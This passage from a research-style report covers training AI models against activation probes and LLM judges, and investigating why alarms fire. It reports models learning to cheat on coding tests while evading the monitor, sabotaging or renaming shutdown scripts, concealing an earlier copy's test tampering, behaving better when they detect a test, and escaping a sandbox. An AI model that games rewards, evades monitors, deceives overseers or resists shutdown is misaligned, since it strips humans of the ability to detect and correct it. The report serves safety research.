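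Very large penalties caused a different failure. When the penalty rose with the probe's score and could reach twice the reward for a correct answer, the model in 40% of runs ended up giving replies that did not attempt the problem. These replies earned almost no reward but avoided the penalty. The probe's scores had drifted by 0.62 in these runs, more than twice the usual amount.

The filter prevented drift, presumably because flagged replies no longer pushed the model in any direction. It didn't prevent cheating that the probe missed, and it didn't help the judges at all. Even when the team used the correct labels to remove every cheating reply, four of ten runs still ended in cheating. The remaining replies included some that replaced the test function but solved the problem anyway, and others that tried to cheat and failed. These replies sustained the habit, and the model received no penalty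 that would have discouraged it. A filter that also removes harmless near misses can therefore work better than one that removes only replies that actually cheat.

Easier problems helped with or without an alarm. The team swapped in easier problems, which raised the share the model could solve at the start from 20% to 49%. Without any alarm, the share of runs that cheated then fell from 100% to 60%, and cheating began about 70 steps later. Doubling the length of training barely changed these results, so the easier problems did more than delay the cheating.

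The team then applied these lessons to the medical and biography tasks. They lowered the alarm's threshold so it caught more cheating, replaced the hardest prompts with easier ones, and either used the probe as a filter instead of a penalty or used a more capable judge. The table shows the change in the share of cheating replies, compared with training without an alarm.

| Task and alarm | Simple penalty | Redesigned |
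|---|---|---|
| Medical, probe | no reduction | −22.4 points |
| Medical, judge | some reduction | −23.2 points |
| Biographies, probe | no reduction | −9 points |
| Biographies, judge | no reduction | −86.2 points |

In the medical task, both redesigned alarms reduced cheating to the level of a model trained without the loophole. The probe did much worse on invented facts, the failure most like the retailer's. It had detected 68% of them in tests, but it detected only about 30% of those that appeared as the model learned to cheat.

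These results all come from one small model that answered without written reasoning. Wong and colleagues also note that none of their methods eliminated cheating without some loss of performance.

Results from an earlier version of the coding task, which the same team posted in December 2025, looked far more promising. A penalty from a linear probe that was right about 80% of the time stopped the cheating in all three runs. With a monitor that made random errors and was right 90% of the time, the model still cheated in one run in three. The later results reversed this ranking. The team wondered whether the probe was detecting an early sign of cheating.

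Chance could account for much of the difference. If half of such runs cheat, three runs will all be clean one time in eight. The later runs were also longer (400 steps rather than 200), but that can't fully explain the difference, because the evasion was already visible in their first 200 steps. The two probes differed as well, and the later results suggest that a probe's training data matter a great deal. A developer should give the later result more weight because it comes from ten seeds rather than three.

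### Using a probe to reward corrections

A team at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, got a much better result by using probes to reward a model for correcting itself. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, worked with Gemma-3-12B and questions that call for long, factual answers. Checking such answers properly takes a capable model with web search, which is too expensive to do for every reply in training. They paid for enough checks to train four probes and used the probes from then on:

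1. One probe finds the factual claims in the model's answer.
2. Another estimates whether each claim is made up.
3. When it flags a claim, the model gets a separate prompt that asks whether to keep, retract or correct the claim, and it writes a short passage accordingly.
4. Two further probes, one for retractions and one for corrections, score that passage. The score, multiplied by ratings for readability and relevance, is the reward.

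The full system combined the trained model with probes and inserted the best of 32 attempted corrections into the text as the model wrote. After 360 training steps, this system invented 58% fewer claims than the original model. Only 10 of the 58 points came from the trained model inventing less. Another 35 came from the effect of the inserted corrections on the rest of the answer, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. Without reinforcement learning, the same probes and insertions reduced the original model's invented claims by about 31%.

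The 10% figure is more relevant for a developer who wants to know what the reward does to the model. It doesn't seem to come from caution, since the trained model made about as many factual claims per answer as the original (63.4 and 63.6). Prasad and colleagues put the cost of scoring the first 300 steps at about $3,800, compared with $344,000 for the model with web search.

As in the lie-detector experiments described earlier, the reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model, so the model being trained couldn't earn reward by encoding the same words differently.

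Prasad and colleagues then checked whether the probes worked on the trained model's own activations. The detection probes caught 56–61% of the made-up claims, and 85–88% of the claims they flagged were made up. Training had never rewarded or penalised those probes' scores, so the reward probes were the harder test. The team used the reward probes to choose the best of 32 corrections, first with the frozen copy's activations and then with the trained model's. The success rates were almost the same, although this check used only one seed.

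Goodfire's blog post *Features as Rewards*, which shares the paper's title, concludes that changing behaviour was far easier than changing representations. The experiment doesn't quite support this, because the model would have earned no reward for changing its representations. It does show that training for the reward didn't damage the probes as a side effect. The paper is more careful, and allows that the model might learn to evade the probes with further training.

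A frozen copy also does not prevent evasion through wording, as the lie-detector experiments showed. The same kind of system, Gemini with web search, supplied the labels for Prasad and colleagues' probes and judged the final results. If it tends to label certain false claims as true, the probes may have learned the same error, and the 58% would include false claims that Gemini judged to be true. The team did check samples by hand.

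### Discounting the reward for shortcuts

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, reduced cheating on a coding task similar to the one above by including a probe score in GRPO's comparison of replies. They computed a "shortcut" direction, a difference-of-means vector, from 60 pairs of sentences, none about code. In each pair, one sentence described gaming a measure and the other described doing the work. The direction separated cheating from honest replies with an AUROC of 0.97, while directions for wordiness, formality and code style performed close to chance.

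For each reply, they computed z, the number of standard deviations by which its shortcut score exceeded the average for its group. In the version that worked best, replies with a positive z had their reward changed to

r′ = r · (1 − 2 · sigmoid(z))

and the rest kept theirs. A cheating reply that earned 3.5 points and had a z of 1 would end up with about −1.6.

Under this rule, any reply with an above-average score loses its whole reward or more, because sigmoid(z) is at least one half whenever z is positive. Even in a group with no cheating, that should happen to about half of the correct replies. But when Wu and Tang trained Phi-4-mini without the loophole, the rule hardly affected its coding. The model solved 15.0% of test problems with the rule and 15.2% without it.

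With the loophole open, the rule cut cheating from 99.9% of test replies to 24.9% in Phi-4-mini, and from 78.9% to 15.1% in Llama-3.2-3B. Two Qwen models improved by similar amounts. A penalty from a language-model judge worked slightly less well, leaving cheating at 31.6% in Phi-4-mini and 23.6% in Llama-3.2-3B. Removing the shortcut direction from the activations while the models wrote their training replies left cheating at 72.3% and 53.4%, respectively.

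It isn't clear why this penalty worked so much better than the general probe that Wong and colleagues used. The shortcut direction was better at recognising the cheating. The comparison within each group may also have helped, because it leaves no fixed threshold for a model to stay under. But the two papers measured success differently, and Wu and Tang trained for half as many steps. They confirmed that training doesn't move the shortcut direction, but only in models trained without the penalty. The check matters most in models trained with a penalty, because that is when Wong and colleagues found drift to be a problem.

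### When honesty is the easier route

The experiments so far suggest that a model tends to evade the alarm when honest replies seldom earn a reward. Wu and Tang tested this by limiting how many correct replies could count at each step. The lower the limit, the sooner the model turned to cheating. Without a limit, the models first tried to cheat and failed, then worked honestly for about 15 steps. When honest work earned too little reward, they went back to cheating, with more success. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini never went back to cheating.

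| Experiment | Use of the score | Activations scored | Honest reward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues, coding | Penalty | Model in training | Scarce | Most runs cheated, and scores drifted |
| Wu and Tang | Discount on the reward | Model in training | Scarce | Cheating fell to 15–25% of replies |
| Prasad and colleagues | Main reward | Frozen copy | Easy to earn | Fewer made-up claims, and the probes still worked |

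A model that can't solve a hard programming problem has no honest way to earn the 3 points, whereas a model that has made something up can always retract it without knowing the right answer. This difference probably explains a good part of Prasad and colleagues' success, but their experiment also differed from the others in its use of a frozen copy, its readability checks, its model and its task. Nobody has varied these one at a time.

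The retailer can use this before it does anything with the alarm. If its reviewers give "I can't see that refund yet, so I'll check" nearly as many points as a confident answer, the assistant always has an honest reply it can give. If the retailer can look up refunds in the ledger during training, it should base the reward on the ledger. Wu and Tang admit that taking away a model's permission to edit its tests is usually simpler than any method that uses its activations.

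### Should developers train on internals at all?

Some people think developers should never do any of this. *The Most Forbidden Technique* (Mowshowitz, 2025), the best-known statement of that view, argues that developers should train only on a model's final output, and never on the method that produced it or on the tools for analysing that method. Developers use those tools to detect misbehaviour, and training on them teaches the model to defeat them. Eliezer Yudkowsky made much the same argument in 2022, writing that rewarding a model for not setting off a detector of bad thoughts selects partly for better thoughts and partly for bad ones that are harder to detect.

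In the run where the probe's detection rate fell from 89% to 48%, the result was close to what this argument predicts, even though the model had no bad behaviour to hide. Prasad and colleagues' result is evidence that "never" is too strong, at least when the probe detects made-up facts and reads a frozen copy of the model.

Neel Nanda, a co-author of the coding experiments, had defended this research in February 2026, before those results came out. He argued that all training puts pressure on some imperfect measure of what the developer wants, and he saw no basic reason to accept that for outputs and forbid it for activations. Some goals, such as doing the right thing for the right reason, may also be easier to specify with activations. In his view, training takes the easiest route, so a probe only has to be harder to evade than the good behaviour is to learn. The experiments with easier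 problems fit this argument well.

Critics replied that a developer who trains only on a model's outputs can still check its activations to see whether the model has really changed. If the developer has trained on the activations and they no longer show a problem, there is nothing deeper to check. Nanda answered that there are many different tools for reading activations, and that one may still work when another breaks. He also doubted that today's tools are good enough for their loss to matter much, since he knew of no lie detector he would trust.

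The evidence is mixed on whether monitors not used in training keep working after a model learns to evade the one that was. In the coding task, drift was concentrated near the layer that the penalised probe read, so a probe at a distant layer might have kept working. But when a model learned to evade a language-model judge, Qwen3 235B, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by 30–34%.

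Defenders also disagree about refitting a probe during training. Nanda worries more about refitting than about using a frozen probe, because refitting could eventually produce a model that no probe can read. After training against a frozen probe, it is probably still possible to fit a new one. In the honesty experiment described earlier, new probes still worked after training with refitted ones, but that test was too narrow to settle whether Nanda is right.

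Critics also object that if a method appears to stop cheating and helps a product, developers will adopt it without first showing that it leaves their monitoring intact. Nanda thought this unlikely soon with the largest models, because their training software would need awkward changes. Someone replied that the changes would take a few days, and Nanda conceded that a probe used only as a reward would be easier to implement than he had suggested. Goodfire already sells a platform for shaping models with this kind of tool.

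Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, agrees with Mowshowitz about language models but argues for an exception. In Byrnes's account, human brains safely do something similar. People feel bad when they merely believe that a distant friend is suffering, so some part of the brain must be reading their beliefs and turning them into a reward. The reward changes what people want but doesn't directly change what they believe, so it doesn't teach them to hide the belief from the part that reads it. Language models lack this division because the same training changes everything at once.

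In February 2026 Byrnes added a correction. If a system already has a way of deceiving that doesn't trigger the detector, and happens to use it, the reward will make it do so more often. With the frozen copy, the reward likewise can't alter the activations that the probe reads, but it can still reinforce any wording that the probe gets wrong.

### Keeping one measure out of training

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has proposed a condition that both sides could accept. Under it, a developer may train on some measures of misbehaviour as long as it keeps at least one other out of training and doesn't train on anything that closely resembles the one held out. This would permit Prasad and colleagues' method if the developer had some other way to check the facts.

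It is hard to tell in advance which measures count as similar. Two measures can share blind spots from the start, or they can begin with different ones and still get worse together under training. For example, an operator might reasonably have treated the judges in the coding task as independent checks because they came from different companies. A test that doesn't depend on the reply looking right is safer. For the coding task, Wong and colleagues closed the loophole and counted how many problems the model could solve. For the retailer, the refund ledger provides such a test.

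A ledger can't show whether the alarm still works, so the retailer also needs to repeat the earlier drift test on stored lies. Those lies have to stay out of the probe's training data, and collecting them from more than one source would help.

A measure can also lose its value without being part of the reward. Suppose the retailer trains an assistant, tests it against the held-out measure, and retrains with new settings whenever the assistant fails. Suppose also that the measure passes every honest assistant and 10% of the dishonest ones. If half of the training runs produce a dishonest assistant, about 9% of the assistants that pass are dishonest. If the training method is so poor that nine runs in ten produce one, the figure is 47%. A developer who keeps retraining until an assistant passes should count the failures. After many failures, a pass is much weaker evidence that the assistant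 is honest, and it makes more sense to find out what is going wrong in training than to try again.

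## How can one find out why an alarm fired?

At each step of a causal follow-up on the retailer's flagged refund message, the investigator should record both the alarm's score and whether the reply is false according to the refund ledger. The easiest tests need only the text of the conversation. Others need access to the activations, and the most resource-intensive need new training runs.

Suppose the investigator suspects a failed ledger lookup and repairs it. There are four possible results:

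| Alarm score | False replies | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Fall | The failed lookup leads to both the signal and the failure |
| Falls | No change | A confound: the alarm responded to the failed lookup, which doesn't cause the false replies |
| No change | Fall | The failed lookup causes false replies, but the alarm responds to something else |
| No change | No change | The failed lookup is irrelevant, or another cause hides its effect |

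If both fall, the flagged feature may cause the false date, or the two may only share a cause, as with the soothing tone in the earlier example. To find out which, the investigator has to change the activations directly, because editing the prompt changes the feature and the false date together.

Most published investigations began with a strange behaviour rather than an alarm, so they tracked only the failures. Their methods work for alarms too if the investigator also records the alarm's score.

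### Run it again

A language model usually picks each token partly at random, so one prompt can produce many different replies. An investigator can save the exact prompt, tool results and settings, then run the case again, say 100 times. Suppose 60 of the replies are false. If the alarm fires on 54 of the false replies and 36 of the 40 true ones, which is 90% of each, it is responding to something the runs share, such as the topic. If it fires on 54 false replies but only 2 true ones, it is responding to something that accompanies the falsehood, though this could still be a by-product.

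Small samples can mislead. With 30 runs of each version of a prompt and a failure rate near one half, a difference of 25 percentage points can arise by chance. Even 1,000 runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of about 0.3%.

When a model writes out its reasoning, the investigator can also rerun it from partway through. Aditya and Gerson, in *Why did my model do that?*, did this with a guessing game in which Kimi K2 Thinking, an open reasoning model, could cheat by opening the file that held the answer. Its reasoning typically mentioned cheating only near the end, but how the reasoning began affected whether the model cheated. It cheated in 65% of the runs continued from one opening paragraph and 38% of those continued from another. An alarm that fired at the first mention of cheating would have pointed the investigator to the wrong place.

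### Change one detail

The next test is to edit the prompt and rerun it. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues automated this in *Would this change your answer?* (2026) with a system called CHIVE. One language model searches a target model's replies for unexpected behaviour, and an agent then tries 5 to 15 prompt edits to find out what causes it. A complete investigation costs about $1–2.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a program containing the function randomNum(max, min). It said that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, but the true range is 2 to 11. It got the range wrong in 26 of 30 replies. After the agent renamed the parameters a and b, only 1 of 30 replies was wrong. The names therefore caused the error, at least in this prompt, but the experiment doesn't show what the model computes from them.

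Karvonen and colleagues tested whether reading a model's activations in more detail could replace making the edits. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a proposed edit and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. In some conditions it could also use a tool that reads the target model's activations: a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder (which turns activations into sentences) or an activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about activations). None of the tools improved its predictions. Their output usually described both the edited detail and the behaviour but rarely connected them. For edits that did change the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's output included an explicit causal link only 0.6% of the time.

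Such readings can still help establish what happened. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes an investigation of transcripts that the company's monitoring had flagged. In one, an early version of the model reported that a strategy "wins decisively" in its test runs, although it had no way to run code. The readout at those tokens included "never actually ran it in the session", which suggests that the model's activations encoded that the result was fabricated. To find out whether that representation contributed to the false report, someone would have to change the representation and see whether the report changed.

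### An agent that avoided shutdown

In 2025 the research group Palisade reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Possible explanations included unclear instructions and a drive for self-preservation. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* compared the two using Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The model had to request maths problems one at a time with a command, then submit all its answers at the end. With the third problem came a message that the next request would shut the model down. If it obeyed, it could never submit its answers. The team ran each version of the test 1,000 times:

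| Version | Runs with immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Original instructions | 7% |
| Advance notice that the model must allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Clear statement that shutdown takes priority over the task | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

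The team counted anything except an immediate request for the next problem as non-compliance, including attempts to submit answers early or to read the shutdown script. The 7% figure therefore doesn't mean that the model sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93% of runs. More worryingly, in some runs of the second version the model tried to rename the script or remove permission to run it.

The idea of clarifying the instructions came from the model's written reasoning. In runs where the model had advance notice and did not comply, its reasoning repeatedly mentioned the need to finish the task or save progress. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied fully under the clarified instructions, over 500 runs.

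These results are strong evidence that conflicting instructions caused most of the behaviour, but weaker evidence against self-preservation. The team raised the stakes only after compliance had reached 100%, when a mild preference for survival might not show. A more sensitive test would add the threat of replacement to the version with 84% compliance and check whether compliance falls.

The clarified instructions also changed two things at once. They told the model what took priority, and they told it to keep requesting problems, because in some runs it had accepted the shutdown by doing nothing, which counted as non-compliance. Nobody knows how much of the rise from 84% to 100% came from each change. In 89% of the non-compliant runs with advance notice, the model's reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

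Palisade's clarifications didn't eliminate the resistance, and in Google DeepMind's tests they worked less well than Google DeepMind's own. In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, a later paper covering more than 100,000 trials on 13 models, Palisade also found that the wording of the instruction mattered. Oddly, models were less likely to obey when the instruction was in the system prompt, the part of the input normally reserved for the developer. Google DeepMind concluded that behaviour in this environment is too sensitive to wording to reveal whether a model has a mild preference for survival.

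A commenter on the Google DeepMind post accepted the data but not the explanation. The commenter suggested that the model may have worked out that avoiding shutdown helps with almost any goal, and that the clear instruction merely outweighed this reasoning. The reasoning could then return in situations that no instruction covers. A member of the team replied that a narrower explanation is enough to account for the results, namely that the model resists because shutdown would interrupt its assigned task. Clarifying this agent's instructions makes sense under either explanation, but the two lead to different expectations about how it will behave in other situations.

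### Compare minimal pairs

An edit that works on one prompt may depend on details specific to that prompt. The investigator can test a specific explanation by building many minimal pairs, which are pairs of inputs that differ only in the suspected cause. The blackmail scenarios with a shared opening, described earlier, were minimal pairs.

Aditya and Gerson used such a comparison on DeepSeek R1. During a maths test, the model found a note, apparently from an earlier copy of itself. The copy had made the questions trivially easy so that nobody could assess the model for use in autonomous weapons. Asked later in the test whether it had noticed anything suspicious, R1 answered no in 46.9% of runs.

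R1 might have been lying to keep itself out of weapons. But the rate fell to 7.4% when the note came from a whistleblowing developer who gave the same reason, while other models' rates fell by at most half. In its reasoning, R1 often mentioned that it was "the same model" as the author of the note and should act consistently.

The team then checked two other explanations. One was that R1 had not realised the note counted as suspicious, but when the earlier copy had tampered with the test for fun, R1 concealed it in only 1 of 86 runs. The other was that R1 trusted its own note more, but its reasoning questioned the note about as often in both versions (12.2% and 16.6% of runs).

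Finally, the team repeatedly regenerated any sentence about the earlier copy while R1 was reasoning. Deception fell to 33.0%, so those sentences accounted for only part of the effect. Deception also fell sharply when the note didn't include the line "I hope you understand why I did this."

A deception alarm that fired on these runs would have been right. But an operator who blamed the deception on R1's views about weapons would probably have chosen a less useful fix than keeping notes from earlier copies out of the agent's workspace.

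### How prompt tests mislead

One cause can hide another, so if an edit has no effect, the detail may still matter once a stronger cause is gone. In another of Aditya and Gerson's tests, Kimi K2.5 was improving an email to investors when it found that the company's main client used its product to track an ethnic minority in Myanmar. It told the investors in 65% of runs. Moving the story to Sweden lowered this only to 59%, which could be chance. After the team removed several other reasons for concern, the same change lowered the rate from 19% to 3%.

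The model's stated reasons were a poor guide to how much each factor mattered. When it had to justify its edits, it mentioned protecting investors every time and ethics 84% of the time. But removing the ethical problem had the largest effect of any single edit, cutting disclosure from 65% to 35%.

An edit can also do more than the investigator intended. In *How to design environments for understanding model motives*, Gerson and Aditya examined a test in which R1 read that it would be retrained if it scored above 50% in arithmetic. It scored at or below 50% in about 60% of runs. This looked like self-preservation, but R1's reasoning suggested that it was confused, because the prompt mentioned seeing whether it could be deployed, which made a low score look like the goal.

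Two sets of edits meant to clear this up cut the rate to 6.5% and 4.2%, compared with about 1% when R1 had a reason to do well. This makes confusion the more likely explanation. However, each set combined three changes, and both presented the threat as text not meant for models, so the rate may also have fallen because the threat had less influence on R1.

### Swap activations between runs

Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. It works best with two prompts that have the same number of tokens and differ in one respect. In the retailer's case, the ledger lookup could return a refund status in one prompt and an error in the other.

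1. Run the prompt with the working lookup and save the activations.
2. Run the prompt with the failed lookup, but at one layer and token, substitute the saved activations.
3. Let the later layers finish, and measure how the reply changes.
4. Repeat this at other layers and tokens, then copy in the opposite direction.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that the direction of copying determines what the test shows. Copying activations from the good run into the bad one tests whether they are sufficient to restore the good reply, while copying from the bad run into the good one tests whether the good run's activations were necessary for it. As with ablation, the test is inconclusive if the reply doesn't change, because the model may carry the lookup result along another route.

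To test the alarm's own signal, the investigator can swap only the part of the activation that lies along the probe direction v:

h′ = h + ((g − h)·v) v

Here v has length 1, h is the activation in the current run and g is the one from the other run. h′·v equals g·v, so the probe gives the score it would have given in the other run. If the false replies become rarer, the flagged signal probably helps cause them. If they become rarer only when the whole activation is swapped, the cause passes through this layer along other directions, as expected if the signal and the failure merely share a cause.

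Patching usually disturbs a model less than setting activations to zero, because the substituted numbers come from a real run. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, treats zeroed activations as abnormal by construction and recommends zeroing only when no suitable pair is available. But real numbers in an unfamiliar combination can also be abnormal. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that different ways of altering the prompt can lead to different conclusions about the same model, and recommends replacing words with similar ones. Its experiments used models with up to 6 billion parameters, so the details may differ for larger ones.

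The measure used to judge a patch's effect can also mislead. Suppose the assistant is choosing between "complete" and "pending", and the logit of "complete" is 6 higher. One patch cuts the difference from 6 to 3, and a further patch cuts it from 3 to 0. Both patches have the same effect on the logits, but the first lowers the probability of "complete" from 99.8% to 95.3%, and the second lowers it from 95.3% to 50%. An investigator who looked only at probabilities would think the first patch had little effect.

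Long reasoning is harder to patch because two runs soon contain different words, so their tokens no longer line up. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by keeping the written response fixed. They train a small module to edit the activations until the model's predictions under one prompt match those it would make under another. The places where the edits matter most are candidates for patching. They used this method to study how a suggestion in the prompt influences two reasoning models that don't mention it in their reasoning.

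### Suppress the signal

When no matching pair exists, the investigator can steer or ablate the flagged direction, with the controls described earlier. Anthropic has done this with a signal that indicates a model is treating its situation as a test. This signal is especially important because a model that behaves well only when it detects a test could pass every safety check and still misbehave in use.

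Suppressing the signal in Claude Sonnet 4.5 revealed misbehaviour that the ordinary test had missed. *Balancing rigor and utility* recounts that the measured rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to 8% when researchers subtracted a vector for test awareness.

The result for Claude Opus 4.6 is more ambiguous. As quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic found that suppression modestly increased some misaligned behaviour, especially cooperation with misuse, and had little effect on its other tests. Anthropic offered two interpretations. The model may be more likely to help with misuse when it doesn't detect signs of a test, in which case ordinary tests make it look safer than it is. Or checking for signs of a test may be part of how the model recognises a suspicious request. Suppressing the signal would then remove a defence that also works with real users, making the steered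 model look worse than the deployed one.

Mowshowitz says this shouldn't be hard to test. One way would be to steer the model on harmful requests from real traffic that show no sign of being a test. If the model became more cooperative on those too, the direction would have to represent something besides awareness of tests.

Steering reduced how often Opus 4.6 wrote that it might be in a test, but had much less effect on awareness that the model didn't put into words. An investigator who sees little change in behaviour should therefore check whether the edit changed what it was meant to.

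A similar test on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, gave a similar pattern. hugobowne's *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, reports more cooperation with misuse and limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. It also describes a comparison of six steering conditions in which more test awareness tended to accompany more misaligned behaviour. One would expect the opposite if awareness simply made the model behave better, but six data points are very few.

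Anthropic reported that in 43% of its automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, a judge model connected internal signs of test awareness to a choice the audited model made, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. These figures come from a judge reading transcripts, not from an intervention. As cheema argues in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), readers of the system card still can't tell whether awareness made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

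### Trace the behaviour to training

The most resource-intensive tests change the training data. The best-known example, which also uses steering, is *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on bad advice in fields such as health, law and car maintenance, with 6,000 examples per field. This caused emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour described earlier. For example, when asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Models trained on correct advice in the same fields didn't become misaligned, so the cause was the bad advice, not the topics or the fine-tuning itself.

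The team used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to find out what had changed inside the models. They ran 44 test questions through the original and fine-tuned models and selected the 1,000 features whose average activation had risen most. These features were only correlated with the misbehaviour, so the team steered GPT-4o with each one and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment without making more than 10% of the replies incoherent. Subtracting those ten features from the misaligned models reduced their misbehaviour.

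The most powerful of the ten features responded in ordinary text to quotations from morally questionable characters, so Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature. Several others responded to sarcasm. They suggest that GPT-4o had learned to imitate such characters from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthened its imitation of characters who would give that advice, including their other behaviour.

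The toxic persona feature also worked as an alarm. It separated every misaligned model in the study from the aligned ones, and it could give early warning. When the team mixed good and bad examples in different proportions, the feature's activation rose substantially with only 5% bad examples, while the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misbehaviour appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad.

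Wang and colleagues found it surprisingly easy to repair a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. They fine-tuned it on correct code, and after 35 steps of four examples each, its misalignment score was 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous answer. Fine-tuning on correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving a score of 0.5%. But that model was still more likely to write insecure code, so unrelated data suppressed the broad misbehaviour better than it removed the original habit.

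This repair didn't use the toxic persona feature, and it would presumably have worked even if nobody had found the feature. The feature was useful for early warning and for explaining why training a model on bad car advice leads it to suggest bank robbery.

Parts of that explanation are still missing. Steering with the toxic persona feature produced more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, and no single feature reproduced any fine-tuned model's pattern of misbehaviour. The team doesn't know how the features interact. Their case was also easy, because the misbehaviour was known, a grader could readily detect it, and the fine-tuning run they had to examine was short.

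Sometimes a developer doesn't know which data to suspect. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) takes the first few tokens of random text and compares a model's activations on them before and after fine-tuning. Adding the difference to the model's activations while it writes makes it produce text that resembles the fine-tuning data. This may work much less well after broad training on many tasks. Karvonen and colleagues point out that the reading tools in their test failed, but had helped in earlier studies of narrowly fine-tuned models.

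A resemblance to some training data is only a lead. If the retailer suspects the reassuring replies in its training set, it has to retrain the assistant without them and compare the result with a version retrained without an equal number of other replies.

### How much explanation is enough?

The operator needs to know enough to predict what the chosen action will do.

| What the operator knows | Main evidence | What it can justify |
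|---|---|---|
| The alarm predicts the failure | Tests on realistic traffic | Blocking or review |
| A detail of the input causes the failure | Prompt edits and minimal pairs | Changing an instruction, tool or workflow |
| The flagged feature drives the failure | Patching or steering with controls | Editing that feature, or watching it during training |
| Certain training data caused the failure | Retraining with and without the data | Removing or counteracting the data |
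| How the model computes the failure, step by step | Detailed analysis of its circuits | Predictions about situations nobody has tested |

An operator doesn't have to work down this table in order. Google DeepMind found an effective change to the instructions without looking at any activations. Wang and colleagues showed that certain features drive misalignment, though they didn't know the circuit, the chain of computations that connects those features to the model's words. Their steering results are enough to justify further use of the features in similar models, as long as someone keeps measuring the behaviour itself.

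Aditya and Gerson suggest judging an explanation by whether it predicts behaviour in conditions the investigator hasn't tried. By that standard, they have little confidence in their understanding of DeepSeek v3.2, another model in the maths-test experiment, because its behaviour depended on particular combinations of who had tampered with the test and why.

The retailer can apply the same standard. If failed lookups cause the false refund dates, repairing the lookup should nearly eliminate them in new conversations, and the retailer can check this against the ledger. It can then make the repair without knowing which layers produce the false date. But if the assistant guesses whenever a tool fails, it will also invent delivery dates when the parcel tracker is down. The retailer can check for this by switching the tracker off in a test.

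## When should an alarm trigger a causal investigation?

There appears to be no industry standard for when an alarm should trigger a causal investigation. The closest public rules come from OpenAI, and the numerical ones cover how fast staff must stop a model and how soon the company discloses an incident. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) includes investigations of misalignment incidents among its early guidelines, which the company expects to change. In *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026), OpenAI research lead Kai Chen says the industry has no shared framework even for disclosure. Google and Anthropic have published cascades, but *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026) points out that both target misuse by users and don't address problems such as a model learning to evade a probe.

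The triggers and cost rule below are therefore a proposal based on evidence about how alarms fail. Nobody has tested them together.

### Stop first, then look for the cause

An operator can pause an agent before anyone knows why the alarm fired. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes such a rule for the company's own training runs and tests. Probes score every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. The company expects the teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the flag is false.

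Half an hour is long enough to read a log but not to run a causal follow-up, so the rule makes a pause the default. The rule may still be too slow, because the company also allows up to 30 minutes to issue the alert, so an agent could carry on for an hour. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that needed only an hour to find a hole in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to keep it off the open internet. The model then posted its results publicly on GitHub, despite instructions to post them only to Slack.

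A rule like this also depends on a working off switch. On September 20, 2026, an agent training on a search task used a gap in OpenAI's network settings to send a question to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news summary of OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* and related reports, monitors flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the job. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the kill switch had failed.

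OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1 while it looked for the cause, and added blocks in two independent layers. It also has a central system, described in OpenAI's *Control Room*, that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Output also stops if that system goes down.

The retailer could follow the same order. It can lift a block or a pause the next day if the alarm was wrong. Suppose it retrains the assistant on Monday to stop the alarm, then learns on Friday that failed ledger lookups were the cause. The lookups still fail, the new model may have learned to evade the alarm, and nobody can reproduce Monday's flagged replies unless someone kept the old weights.

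Reversible steps aren't always harmless. If the retailer stops an agent halfway through issuing 4,000 refunds, some customers may be refunded twice when it restarts. Some irreversible steps also needn't wait for an investigation. Cancelling a leaked password is permanent in practice, but issuing a new one takes little effort. The operator should ask how much harm each step would do if the alarm were wrong, and reversibility is only a rough guide to that.

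### One alarm on a severe action

A single alarm is enough to start an investigation if the model was about to do something severe and irreversible, such as wiping the refund ledger. If investigators wait for a second alarm, the model could cause that kind of damage in the meantime.

The operator should look for evidence of the action itself, for instance in the command log. A high score in a conversation about deleting records may reflect only the topic, so it is much weaker evidence than a high score together with a delete command.

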